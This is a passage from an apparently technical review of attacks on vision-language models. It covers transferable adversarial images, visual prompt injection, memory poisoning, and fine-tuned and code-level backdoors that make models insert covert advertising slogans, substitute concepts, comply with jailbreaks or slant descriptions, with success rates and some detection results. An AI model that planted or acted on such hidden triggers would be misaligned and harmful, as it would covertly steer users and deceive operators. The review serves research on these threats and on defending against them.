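The lowest rate among the five newer models was 56%, on GPT-5.6 Luna, so commercial models from the second half of 2026 were still vulnerable to images that attackers had built without access to the models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, a paper from 2026, shows that such images can also work through the companies' ordinary websites. GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 described an altered photo of a panda as a dog, and mentioned elephants when describing an altered photo of a pizza. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the attack succeeds.

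In both papers, the model misdescribes the image, so these are ordinary adversarial examples. They could fool software that processes images without human review, but not a person who can see the image.

### From a different picture to a chosen sentence

An advertiser needs particular words in the reply, but matching the features of another photo gives little control over wording. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) therefore used a picture of the desired sentence as the target. They also wrote the sentence faintly across the photo and trained the lettering's size and angle together with the other pixel changes. All the changes combined, including the lettering, stayed within 16/255.

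The training matched the photo's features to both the picture of the sentence and the text itself, but matching the picture mattered more. Removing that match cut success on GPT-4o from 74% to 22% under the stricter of two criteria, while removing the faint lettering cut it to 54%. Ding and colleagues found that the lettering alone had little influence unless the user asked about text in the image.

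One test paired 100 photos with a request for a description, and the target reply was a sentence such as "Search ICML website" (ICML is a machine-learning conference). A reply met the loose criterion if it resembled the model's own description of the target picture, for example a description of those words on a black background. A reply could therefore meet this criterion by reporting the words as part of the picture, without recommending anything. The strict criterion compared the reply with the target sentence itself. In a separate test with 100 science questions, the attack was meant to make the model answer "None of the above" every time.

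| Model | Description, loose criterion | Description, strict criterion | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 53% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 79% | 81% | 79% |
| Claude 4.5 | 8% | 7% | 2% |

Ding and colleagues describe the strict criterion as requiring the exact sentence, but they counted any reply that a judge model scored above 0.3 for similarity as a success. For GPT-4o, the average score over all 100 photos was 0.339. If an exact match scores 1, at most 16 of the 74 successes can have been exact, since the other 58 must each have scored more than 0.3. The same calculation gives at most 15 exact replies for Gemini 2.5 and 12 for GPT-5. The commercial models seldom produced the exact sentence, though their replies were often related to it.

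The results for the science questions are stronger. GPT-4o's average score was 0.820, the same as its success rate, which suggests that nearly every success was a full match. "None of the above" is also a natural reply to a multiple-choice question, so a student might believe it. This comes closer to covert steering than any of the other attacks on commercial models. But the answer was the same whatever the question, so anyone who asked several would soon become suspicious.

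Trained images almost always failed on Claude 4.5, but they have worked on other Claude models. Ding and colleagues used an older transfer attack called FOA to make Claude 4.5 describe or repeat a sentence, and it succeeded on at most 6% of the photos. When Jia and colleagues used FOA to make Claude Opus 4.8 describe a different photo, it succeeded in 58% of cases. The two tests used different models, targets and numbers of substitute encoders, so it isn't clear which of these made the difference. Claude 4.5's low rate may be partly because a written sentence is harder to transfer than the subject of a photo.

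### Attacks that redirect the user's question

*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* describes an attempt to make a model answer a question the user didn't ask. The altered picture is meant to make the model respond as if the user had asked which animal the picture shows and the picture showed a sheep. The method trains the picture to produce that answer and to recreate the internal state that the attacker's own question and picture produce in the middle layers of an open model. The researchers chose these layers because the model combines the question with the image there.

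The reported average success rate without access to the target's weights is 66%, but this is weak evidence about commercial models. All six targets were open, and most dated from 2023. On the newest, Qwen2.5-VL, the rate was between 13% and 29%, depending on the image set. The average also counts only the substitute model that worked best for each target, which an attacker might not know in advance. The attacker also knows the user's question while training the image, so the method does not solve the problem of unknown questions.

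Images can also change many of a model's answers while rarely planting the attacker's message. *VisInject* (2026) counts the two effects separately. In 6,615 test cases with images meant to work on many questions and models, a judge model found 19 confirmed or partial injections, about 0.3%, or 50 if the weakest traces of a message are included. In each confirmed case, the message suited the kind of picture that carried it. For example, a small Qwen2.5-VL model described a screenshot of code as a web browser and included the attacker's web address.

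### Images that enter an agent's memory

Some AI agents save pictures from earlier conversations and retrieve them later, so a transferred image can also affect later conversations. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, a paper from July 2026, tested altered images in five such memory systems, with GPT-4o as the model that answers. The attack steered the model towards the attacker's chosen visual content in 61.6% of cases on average. When shown unrelated new pictures, three of the systems retrieved the altered images at least 87.5% of the time, while answers about earlier conversations hardly got worse.

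This works on a closed model, and its effect outlasts one exchange. The lasting effect is a false impression of what a picture shows, not a rule such as recommending one company whenever the user asks about stocks. An attacker could use it to make an agent misremember a product in a photo.

### Where topic-specific steering has worked

The attacks that wait for a topic and the attacks that reach commercial models are still different attacks:

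| Study | What the image changes | Does the effect wait for a topic? | Models attacked without their weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and Hein | A recommendation | Yes | Fine-tuned versions of the training model |
| Dobre and colleagues | A recommendation, after the picture has gone | Yes | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Every reply, to one fixed sentence | No | None |
| Jia and colleagues | The description of the picture | No | Commercial models |
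| Ding and colleagues | A description or answer, towards one sentence | No | Commercial models |

The training objectives explain much of this split. Visual Memory Injection trains on whole conversations, so it can reward a normal answer to one question and a planted answer to another. Matching the output of image encoders involves no questions or answers, so it can't specify when a message should appear. An attacker could instead train a delayed message on several complete open models at once, which would take much more computing, but none of these studies tried this on a commercial model. Schlarmann and Hein describe attacking API-only models as an open challenge. For now, people who use open models, or private assistants that companies have built from them, are the most exposed to delayed recommendations.

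## Fine-tuning on poisoned data

An attacker who can change a model's weights can make it hold back a recommendation until the relevant topic comes up, without needing a special image. Because the planted behaviour is part of the model, it can be triggered by photos and questions the attacker has never seen. Attackers usually plant it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples.

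### How examples teach a condition

Each example for fine-tuning a VLM consists of an image, a question and a sample answer. An attacker who wants the model to include a slogan in restaurant advice writes poisoned examples, each with a food photo, a request for a recommendation and a helpful answer that ends with the slogan. Examples on other subjects keep their normal answers, so the model stays useful.

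From these examples alone, the model might learn too broad a rule, such as adding the slogan to every answer about food. The attacker can prevent this by including near misses, which resemble the trigger but have normal answers, such as a photo of sushi with the question "What fish is this?" If training has raised the probability of the slogan to 0.9 after any answer about food, the correct ending of the answer about the fish has a probability of at most 0.1, which adds at least 2.3 to the loss. Training reduces that loss by making the slogan depend on the request for advice as well as on the food.

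The loss is L_clean + λ · L_backdoor, as for the poisoned soft prompts, but training now changes the model's weights. Near misses count towards L_clean. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that compares backdoor attacks on VLMs, uses this formula to distinguish two attackers. An attacker who only contributes data has no control over the training, so λ stays at 1. One who trains and distributes the model can raise λ, add terms to the loss, choose which parts of the model to train, and test the result before publishing it. Only the second attacker can carry out an attack that needs a special loss.

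*BadToken* (2025) describes a backdoor attack that changes individual words in a model's answers. When the attack replaces one word with another, the training data include normal examples to keep the new word from appearing in every answer. When the attack only adds a word, the researchers leave these examples out because they would make the backdoor harder to plant.

### Bias without an artificial trigger

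Many backdoors activate only when the attacker inserts something into the input, such as an odd word or a patch of noise, so they are little use for influencing strangers. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) described a backdoor for text-only models that is triggered by a topic instead. In its main example, the model answers questions about Joe Biden as if each came with the instruction "Describe Joe Biden negatively", and answers other questions normally. The instruction is "virtual" because it never appears in the input.

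This has the same effect as a malicious system prompt that applies only under a certain condition, but an operator won't find the attack by reading the system prompt. It also extends model spinning from task-specific models to general instruction-following models. The attack's weakness is that anyone who reads the training data can see that the sample answers about Biden are hostile.

*Shadowcast* (2024) introduced poisoned examples for VLMs that look correct to a human reader. Suppose the attacker wants a model to describe one thing, A, as if it were another, B. The attacker takes a photo of B with an accurate description and slightly alters its pixels until an image encoder produces features resembling those of a photo of A. A model trained on such examples learns to connect the features of A with text about B. An unaltered photo of A then triggers the false description.

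The paper presents this as the first poisoning attack on VLMs to affect harmless questions from ordinary users. Because a VLM writes whole sentences, the attack can change more than the name of an object. *Phantasia* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026) counts it among attacks that attach favourable words such as "healthy" to harmful things.

But the method seems to work only between related concepts. *BackdoorVLM* used 200 such images to try to make two models call cars bananas, and the method failed every time. The paper notes that the method's inventors designed it for concepts from similar domains. This is a mild restriction for covert steering, since a reader is more likely to believe a description that is close to the truth.

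### Five kinds of harm

*BackdoorVLM* gives the broadest comparison of these attacks. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 clean examples and 200 poisoned ones, a share of about 1%. As is common in visual instruction tuning, they trained the language model and the projection layer and left the image encoder frozen. They tested five harms:

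- **Targeted refusal:** the model declines to answer.
- **Malicious injection:** the model answers normally and then adds a fixed sentence.
- **Jailbreak:** the model complies with a harmful request.
- **Concept substitution:** the model replaces one thing with another, in this case a car with a banana.
- **Perceptual hijack:** the model answers as if every picture were the *Mona Lisa*.

The table gives success rates for three of the twelve attack methods, with LLaVA first and Qwen second. The triggers were a made-up word in the question, a cartoon picture blended over the whole image at 20% strength, and a small patch of noise at a random position.

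| Harm | Trigger word | Blended picture | Small patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | 100% / 100% | 97% / 64% | 0% / 5% |
| Malicious injection | 100% / 100% | 94% / 30% | 0% / 0% |
| Jailbreak | 100% / 100% | 95% / 69% | 32% / 37% |
| Concept substitution | 73% / 78% | 70% / 36% | 17% / 20% |
| Perceptual hijack | 98% / 99% | 94% / 72% | 1% / 3% |

For four of the five harms, every method that used a text trigger, alone or with an image trigger, succeeded in more than 96% of cases. For the fifth, concept substitution, no method exceeded 78% on either model. The jailbreak figures for the patch overstate its effect, because LLaVA also complied in 26% of cases without it.

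Malicious injection is the most similar of the five to an advertisement at the end of a helpful reply. The test counted an attack as successful only if the answer ended with one exact sentence, which announced that the model had a backdoor. The results therefore show that fine-tuning can reliably add a sentence, but not that readers would accept it.

Accuracy on ordinary questions about images fell from 76.7 to about 75.2 on LLaVA and from 83.1 to about 81.7 on Qwen. The researchers compared the poisoned models with the original models rather than with versions fine-tuned on clean data. The drop was almost the same for every attack, which suggests that fine-tuning caused it and the poison contributed little.

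### Why text triggers overpower image triggers

In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a small white square in the corner of an image as a trigger, and its success rate was usually below 3%. They suggest that the square may hardly change the output of the image encoder, which was built to recognise objects, whereas a trigger word enters the language model as the same embedding every time.

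Putting both triggers in every poisoned example doesn't ensure that the backdoor will require both. In one *BackdoorVLM* test, every poisoned example contained a trigger word and a patch. The resulting LLaVA model added the attacker's sentence in 99% of cases when both were present, in 99% with the word alone, and never with the patch alone. The word was enough to predict the sentence in the training data, so the model could fit that data without learning to use the patch.

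The researchers then added two near misses for each poisoned example, one copy with only the word and one with only the patch, both with normal answers. The attack's success rate fell to 46% with both triggers and to 43% with the word alone. This is about what one would expect if the model couldn't detect the patch, since half of the training examples containing the word now ended in the attacker's sentence and such a model couldn't tell which half.

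Near misses worked much better with a patch optimised to produce distinctive features. LLaVA then added the sentence in 97% of cases with both triggers and in 0.2% with the word alone. The same method worked less well on Qwen, where the rates were 67% and 22%. *BackdoorVLM* concludes that text still dominates, but the LLaVA result suggests that much of the imbalance comes from weak image triggers. An attacker with a strong enough image trigger can teach the model to require both triggers.

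An attacker may also be able to plant a backdoor through text and activate it through an image. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) take a model that already responds to a trigger word and alter an image until the encoder and projection layer turn part of it into a vector close to that word's embedding. The image can set off the backdoor without containing any lettering. On the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, some of these images triggered the backdoor several times as often as the original word. The method requires the model's weights and knowledge of the trigger, which the person who planted the backdoor would have.

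### Which parts of the model can carry a backdoor

Developers often train only some parts of a VLM. *BackdoorVLM* tested whether this limits where a backdoor can go, using LLaVA with the small patch as the trigger and raising the number of poisoned examples to 1,000, or about 5%. The last two rows refer to LoRA adapters.

| Part trained | Malicious injection | Concept substitution | Perceptual hijack |
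|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder only | 87% | 41% | 86% |
| Language model only | 92% | 64% | 46% |
| Language model and projection layer | 96% | 65% | 60% |
| All parts | 100% | 77% | 98% |
| Language model and projection layer, LoRA | 99% | 82% | 94% |
| All parts, LoRA | 100% | 21% | 100% |

Whichever parts of the model were trained, the attacker could add a sentence to most answers. Training the encoder worked better for making the model identify different pictures as the *Mona Lisa*, while training the language model worked better for swapping one concept for another. Freezing one of the two therefore gives a developer little protection.

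The LoRA results support the earlier suspicion that shared adapter files are a practical route for attackers. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell to about 72 with adapters that covered the whole model, compared with about 75 with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. The researchers acknowledge that each approach would need its own settings to perform best, so small differences in the table mean little.

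### Does the share or the number of poisoned examples matter?

The small patch never made LLaVA add the attacker's sentence with 200 poisoned examples, but did so in 96% of cases with 1,000. The number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data both rose fivefold, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

Whether a large dataset offers protection depends on whether an attack needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples. If an attack needs 1% of the data, an attacker has to supply about 10,000 examples to poison a set of 1 million. If it needs 200 examples regardless of the total, a single contributor could supply them.

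In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained text-only models from scratch, ranging from 600 million parameters and 6 billion tokens of data to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant, so the share of the data that had to be poisoned fell to about a fortieth from the smallest dataset to the largest. Smaller fine-tuning experiments showed the same pattern.

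This is strong evidence that a low share of poisoned examples does not guarantee safety, but it may not apply equally to every trigger. A made-up word occurs only in the poisoned examples, so no amount of clean data contradicts them. A topic such as food, however, can also appear in the clean data. Suppose a dataset already contains 10,000 requests for food recommendations with normal answers, and an attacker adds 200 with the slogan. Only about 2% of the examples that match the trigger then have the slogan, so training would mostly teach the model to leave it out. For an ordinary topic, the share of poisoned examples within that topic could matter even if their share of the whole dataset does not.

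Zhong and colleagues found a less consistent pattern in VLMs. In one set of tests on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, the attack succeeded 95% of the time with 50 poisoned examples and 5,000 clean ones. With 50 poisoned and 1,000 clean examples, it succeeded only 47% of the time, although the poisoned share was five times as high. With 150 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples, the rate was 36%. The smaller sets involved fewer training steps, which may explain part of the gap. But another version of the attack reached 89% with the smallest set and nearly 100% with the next smallest, so results at these sizes seem to depend heavily on the details of the attack. A success rate for one dataset is therefore a poor guide to how many examples an attacker would need for another.

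### A mismatch between the question and the picture

BadSem, an attack developed by Zhong and colleagues, uses a mismatch between the question and the picture as its trigger, instead of a special word or patch. If the photo shows a cat in a tie, a poisoned model gives the tie's colour when asked about the cat's tie, but answers "Bomb" when asked about the dog's. Neither the photo nor the question would look suspicious on its own, so a filter has to compare the two.

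The researchers created poisoned examples by changing a colour or an object in existing questions. They used three VLMs to check whether the new item was absent from the picture, and kept an example only if at least two classified it as absent. For a second version, they left the questions unchanged and used editing software to recolour or replace the object in the picture. The attacker only contributes data and knows nothing about the model or how its owner will train it.

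The researchers fine-tuned four models with 2 to 11 billion parameters on 5,000 clean examples and 250 poisoned ones. The attack succeeded in 99% to 100% of cases with changed questions and in 91% to 99% of cases with changed pictures. The models' accuracy on clean inputs stayed within about two percentage points of the accuracy of models fine-tuned on clean data.

However, the success rates come from a lenient count. The researchers tried several mismatches for each picture and counted a success if any of them produced the target word. If each mismatch worked half the time and they tried five, the success rate would be about 97%. A stricter measure that counts every attempt rose with the share of poisoned data, but the headline figures aren't based on it.

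The models also gave the target word in response to some questions that fitted the picture. In tests with 100 poisoned examples, this happened in at most about 1% of cases for objects but in up to 6.8% for colours. Adding near misses, which here were normal questions about colours that matched the picture, reduced these false activations, and one for every two poisoned examples was enough. On LLaVA, the false activation rate fell from more than 4% to less than 0.5%, while success with changed pictures fell by less than five percentage points.

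The models learned a narrower condition than "the question is wrong". Those trained on colour mismatches usually ignored object mismatches, and vice versa. Transfer between changed questions and changed pictures varied widely, with success falling from almost 100% to 44% in the worst case.

BadSem's trigger is well hidden, but its answer is not. A user who misjudges a colour and gets the reply "Bomb" will know that something is wrong. The poisoned examples share that answer, so a search for repeated answers in the training data might find them even if nobody noticed the mismatches. An attacker also can't choose which users will make such mistakes, although Zhong and colleagues suggest that children, colour-blind people and users with blurry photos are likely to.

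### The subject of the answer

An advertiser would prefer a trigger that customers set off by talking about a product. *Shadow-Activated Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes BadMLLM, a system that makes a model insert a promotional slogan whenever its answer is about a chosen object. The attack works with users' own photos and questions over several rounds of conversation, and the attacker doesn't have to add anything to the input.

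Yin and colleagues used GPT-4 Vision, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, to create the poisoned data. Because a slogan inserted into an existing answer tends to break its flow, they also constrained the target model's attention during training. This requires control of the training, so the full method suits an attacker who distributes a model better than one who contributes data. The researchers tested the attack on five models, with three objects and two types of slogan, and report that it was effective and left the models useful.

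BadMLLM's condition is broader than the one in the advertising attack by Yao and colleagues, which also requires the user to be asking for a recommendation. A BadMLLM model can advertise in reply to any question whose answer concerns the object, so the slogan reaches more people but testers have more chances to find it.

In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) use the photo's content as the trigger instead. They train a small classifier to rate how strongly a photo shows a chosen concept, such as a dog, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the rating reaches a threshold, they insert the attacker's phrase into the sample answer. Photos just below the threshold keep their normal answers, so they act as near misses. The attacker sets the threshold to get the desired share of poisoned data, and gives the poisoned examples more weight if that share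 is low.

A test for suspicious pixels can't detect such a trigger, because the photo is unaltered. Cleaning the image to remove faint patterns would also leave the dog in place. But an ordinary test set contains many dogs, so a tester would come across the inserted phrase without looking for it. A common trigger is easier to find this way than a secret patch, so an attacker who uses one also has to make the model's answer unremarkable.

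### Answers adapted to the picture

Tran and Nguyen argue that researchers have overestimated how hard VLM backdoors are to detect. Most attacks produce the same text every time, and two adapted detection methods exploit this. One removes words from an answer if a language model scores the answer as much more natural without them. This reduced the success rates of two earlier attacks, TrojVLM from 98.2% to 1.8% and VLOOD from 93.2% to 2.9%. The other blends a suspect picture with several unrelated ones, which changes a normal answer but not a fixed malicious one.

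The Phantasia attack makes a model answer a different question from the one the user asked. The attacker chooses the hidden question in advance, and faint random noise in the image triggers the attack. In the captioning tests, the user wanted a description of the picture, and the hidden request was for an advertising slogan inspired by the scene. The slogan changes with the picture, so that a photo of a surfer produces one about surfing, and there is no fixed phrase to search for.

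Training involves two copies of the model. The first copy, the teacher, learns to answer the hidden question when it receives that question with a noisy image. The second, the student, receives the same noisy image with the user's question and learns to give the teacher's answer. Its loss is:

L = L_answer + α · L_attention + β · L_probabilities

The first term is the usual loss for clean and poisoned answers. The second trains the student to attend to the same parts of the image as the teacher, and the third trains it to assign similar probabilities to each possible word. The attacker needs full control of training but can use public data. Tran and Nguyen fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, and using 3,000 barely improved the results.

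They tested three open models, BLIP, BLIP-2 and LLaVA. Their "attack success rate" measures how closely the answer resembles a reference answer, so it isn't comparable with the rates above. The table gives the scores for BLIP.

| Test set | Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data | Best earlier method | Phantasia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, Flickr8k | 14.9 | 16.4 | 20.4 |
| Captions, Flickr30k | 11.5 | 11.9 | 13.0 |
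| Questions, VQAv2 | 52.9 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| Questions, OKVQA | 72.7 | 70.1 | 73.1 |

In a separate check, every method produced the requested type of text for all noisy images in the captioning tests. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from poisoned answers that vary with the picture. Ordinary fine-tuning on such answers did nearly as well as the teacher-student method and is much simpler, which makes defense harder.

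The word-removal method found nothing to remove from Phantasia's answers. The blending method also missed the attack when the hidden question called for the same kind of answer as the user's, but detected it when the user asked for a caption and the hidden question produced only a couple of words, such as "A house". The attacker also has to avoid hidden questions that apply to few pictures, such as which sport people are playing, because most photos will produce much the same refusal.

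These tests measure whether software can detect the attack, but a user might detect it more easily. Someone who asks for a description and gets a slogan, or asks about an animal and is told which colours are prominent, can see that the answer doesn't fit. Such answers fail the second test for covert steering. Tran and Nguyen suggest a more dangerous case, which they didn't test, in which a driving system names the second-closest object when asked for the closest. That answer would have the right form and could easily go unnoticed.

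The trigger, random noise, is also less natural than the answer. It has no connection with what the user wants, so an advertiser could not use it to reach people who are about to choose a restaurant. Random noise does occur in photos taken in poor light, and Tran and Nguyen see this as an advantage because innocent users could activate the backdoor.

### Backdoors in the model's code

To run a downloaded model, developers need its weights and code that specifies how its layers process the input. Many suppliers provide their own code. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, put a backdoor in that code without changing the learned weights or using poisoned training data.

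The altered code adds a steering vector v to the activations h at one layer, but only if a chosen word appears in the question:

h′ = h + T · v

T is 1 if the trigger word is present and 0 otherwise. Without the word, the model works exactly as before, so the backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. The detector has no trainable parameters, so fine-tuning doesn't disable it. VISOR needed a specially trained image to imitate a steering vector from outside the model, but a supplier who writes the model's code can include the vector itself.

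In the brand-promotion test, the attacker wanted the models to favour BMW. Briglia and colleagues showed each model 50 photos of BMWs and 50 of other cars with the same question about the brand, and calculated the vector from the difference in activations. They added it at a late layer, where they found the model settles on a brand, and used "car" as the trigger word. They then tested LLaVA-1.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on 7,517 photos of other makes. An answer counted as a success if it mentioned BMW and left out the true brand. They describe the success rate as near-perfect on both models and report unchanged accuracy when the trigger word was absent.

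The method is effective and needs few resources, but the test is a weak imitation of advertising. A Toyota owner will notice if the model calls their car a BMW, and the error may not improve their opinion of BMW. The trigger also can't distinguish a request for advice on buying a car from a question about a parked car's colour, although fine-tuning with near misses can teach that distinction. A developer who included a few questions containing the word "car" in a routine test would probably discover the backdoor.

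The same technique can slant search results, but it also makes them noticeably worse. In a test with BLIP, which can find pictures that match a text, the attackers tried to make the top result show a woman more often. The share of searches with a woman in the top result rose from 15.2% to 65.1%, but the share that returned the correct picture first fell from 34.8% to 11.7%.

Briglia and colleagues asked 14 machine-learning practitioners to review clean and altered versions of the code for two models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. The alterations made up about 1% to 1.5% of each file. In the first 15 minutes, nobody raised a security concern, and most preferred the altered version of both models. After the researchers warned them that a backdoor might be present and gave them another five minutes, one participant found it in the Qwen3-VL code and nobody found it in the BLIP code. The group was small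 and had little time, but its task was easier than a real reviewer's, who would have to find the relevant files among many others.

A program that monitors activations did better. It learns from clean inputs how activations normally change from one layer to the next, and flags inputs that depart from that pattern. In a test where the backdoor made Qwen3-VL refuse to answer, the program flagged all 500 triggered prompts and 2.6% of the clean ones. In the search test, it flagged 92.4% of the triggered queries and 9.9% of the clean ones. The program can detect a backdoor only while the backdoor is active, so it has to run whenever the model is in use.

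## One advertising attack carried out at three levels of access

Success rates for written instructions, soft prompts and fine-tuning usually come from different studies, which use different models, tasks and ways of counting successes. Yao and colleagues removed many of these differences by using all three methods to make a model add an advertising slogan to its advice on one subject and to no other answers. The comparison has weaknesses, mostly in its baselines, but it allows a more direct ranking than separate studies do.

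### The rule and the training data

The slogan depends on the subject and on what the user wants. Let T_image be 1 if the picture shows the chosen subject and 0 if it doesn't, T_text be 1 if the user's words mention it, and K be 1 if the user asks for a recommendation. The switch g, which turns the slogan on, is then:

g = max( T_image, T_text ) · K

The maximum is 1 when the subject appears in the picture, the text or both. Multiplying by K prevents the attack from triggering without a request for a recommendation.

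Yao and colleagues built their training data from OK-VQA, a public set of general-knowledge questions about photos. GPT-4o wrote a second version of each question that asked for a recommendation related to the same scene. Software labelled an example as food-related if its text contained any of more than 50 words such as "snack" or "pizza". Otherwise, GPT-4o checked the picture and the text. GPT-4o also expanded OK-VQA's short answers into full replies, and a program added the slogan where the rule required it.

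The result is four groups of examples, illustrated here with food as the subject:

| Group | Example | Slogan? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and request | A pizza: "Can you suggest a similar dish?" | Yes |
| Subject only | A pizza: "Which country is this from?" | No |
| Request only | A blurry television: "Can you recommend a better one?" | No |
| Neither | A desk: "What job does its owner have?" | No |

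The "subject only" and "request only" groups are the near misses that keep the rule narrow.

The researchers built separate sets for food, cars and animals, each with 3,200 training examples and 800 test questions. Each slogan told the user to visit a particular website.

### Three models, three attackers

The target models were InternVL3 with 2 billion parameters, SmolVLM2 with 2.2 billion, and an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL that writes out its reasoning before answering.

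For the system-prompt attack, the researchers wrote the rule in plain English. They tried a longer set of numbered rules before the user's question and a shorter instruction after it. For the soft-prompt attack, they trained 32 vectors on the 3,200 examples and also included the better of the two written prompts in the input.

For the fine-tuning attack, they trained the model's weights on the same examples for up to six passes, with the image encoder frozen.

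### How well each method followed the rule

The table gives F1 scores. The system-prompt column shows the better of the two positions. For comparison, the first column of scores shows what a model would get by adding the slogan to every answer, assuming that test questions meet the trigger as often as training examples do. The published recall figures for food support this assumption, since they fit 188 triggered questions out of 800 (23.5%), close to the 23.6% share in training.

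| Model | Subject | Slogan on every answer | System prompt | Soft prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | Food | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| InternVL3 | Cars | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| InternVL3 | Animals | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| SmolVLM2 | Food | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| SmolVLM2 | Cars | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SmolVLM2 | Animals | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
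| Qwen3-VL | Food | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-VL | Cars | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL | Animals | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Fine-tuning scored highest in eight of the nine rows. On the two smaller models, the system prompt did worse than indiscriminate advertising would have. SmolVLM2 added the food slogan to 7% of the triggered answers and, judging from its precision, to about 16% of the others, so it was not usefully applying the rule.

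Qwen3-VL did apply it. With the system prompt, the model added the food slogan to 90% of the triggered answers, but also to about 12% of the rest. After fine-tuning, it added the slogan to only about 1% of the untriggered answers. In a general assistant, perhaps only one question in a hundred would meet the trigger. If the other rates stayed the same, only about 7% of the slogans from the system prompt would appear where the attacker wanted them, compared with about half of those from the fine-tuned model. Both estimates may be too low, because the test set contains more near misses than everyday questions would.

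The soft prompt beat the system prompt in every row except Qwen3-VL's cars, where its F1 was 0.58 against 0.61. There, the soft prompt added its slogan to only 42% of the triggered answers, but 93% of its slogans were in the right place. The system prompt reached 66% of the triggered answers with a precision of 56%. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but an attacker who feared discovery would probably prefer the soft prompt's higher precision. On InternVL3, however, the soft prompt for cars put more than half of its slogans on the wrong answers.

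### Why cars were harder

Nearly every attack did worst on cars. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which only 12.0% of the car examples met the trigger, compared with 23.6% for food and 27.7% for animals. They give the same explanation for the system prompts, but it can't explain those results because the system-prompt attacks involved no training.

A low share of triggered questions in the test set would explain part of the gap, because it lowers precision. If cars had been as common in Qwen3-VL's test as food, the system prompt's F1 score would have been about 0.70 instead of 0.61, which is roughly halfway to the score for food. The rest of the gap comes from the lower recall.

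The number of triggered examples and their share of the training data don't fully explain the fine-tuning results either. In a separate test, InternVL3 scored 0.97 on the food rule after training on 400 triggered examples, 14.1% of that set. It scored 0.87 on the car rule after training on about 384, or 12.0%. Since these figures are so similar, something about cars, or about how the researchers labelled them, must have made the car rule harder to learn.

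### Were the written prompts a fair test?

Yao and colleagues conclude that a model becomes more vulnerable to written prompts as it gets better at following instructions. That would explain their results, but they can't isolate the cause with only three models. Qwen3-VL is the largest of the three, comes from a different developer and can work through the rule step by step before answering. Comparing it with a version of the same model without the written reasoning would have been useful.

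SmolVLM2 never produced the slogan when the instructions came before the question. The researchers suggest that it gives little weight to system-level instructions at the start of its input. Yet *SmolVLM* (2025) reports that short system prompts clearly improved the model's performance, especially on image tasks. The model evidently uses some instructions in that position, so the rule may have been too complex.

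The two prompts used to test position also differ in length and wording, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of position. Qwen3-VL followed the prompt more accurately when the long version came before the question, while the two small models did slightly better when the short version came after it. Either the position or the simpler wording could have helped the small models.

The amount of effort also differed between methods. The written prompts were fixed drafts, whereas the soft prompts and the fine-tuned weights were the product of training on 3,200 examples. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) gives some idea of how much this matters. It compares methods of adapting the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to a harmless task, finding objects in unusual pictures such as aerial and industrial photos, with ten example images for each of 20 sets. On a scale from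 0 to 100, the average scores were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by hand | 11.3 |
| Best prompt found by automated search | 12.5 |
| Soft prompt of one to three vectors | 14.2 |
| Best of six LoRA adapters | 14.2 |

Automated search closed about two-fifths of the gap between the handwritten prompt and the soft prompt. A similar search would probably have improved the system-prompt advertising attack, as Chen and colleagues' search did for injected commands, but the tasks are too different to assume that it would have closed the same fraction of the gap.

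### What the soft prompt contributed

On InternVL3 and SmolVLM2, the written rule had little effect without the vectors. The rule stayed in the input when the vectors were added, so they may only have made the models obey it. Removing the text after training, or training the vectors without it, would have shown whether the vectors could carry out the attack on their own.

The answer matters for stealth, since unreadable vectors hide nothing if the same rule has to be present in plain English.

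InternVL3 needed more vectors to restrict the slogan to the right answers than to produce it. With 4 vectors, it added the slogan to 95% of the triggered answers about food, but its precision was 63%. With 8 vectors, precision rose to 94% and recall was 87%. With 16 or more vectors, F1 stayed at about 0.95.

Yao and colleagues may also have put the vectors in a poor position. They placed them at the start of the input, before the image, as Lester and colleagues had done with text. Across nine image sets, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* found that vectors between the image and the question scored 12.4 on average, compared with 9.6 for vectors at the start and 8.9 for no vectors. Results varied by 20% to 28% between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, so the exact margin is uncertain. If the pattern also holds for advertising, a better-placed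 soft prompt might match fine-tuning more closely than the scores above suggest.

### Effects on accuracy

The next table shows the share of test questions each model answered correctly. The system-prompt figures use the same positions as the F1 table. The figures for clean fine-tuning (training on the same task without slogans) are calculated from the differences that Yao and colleagues report.

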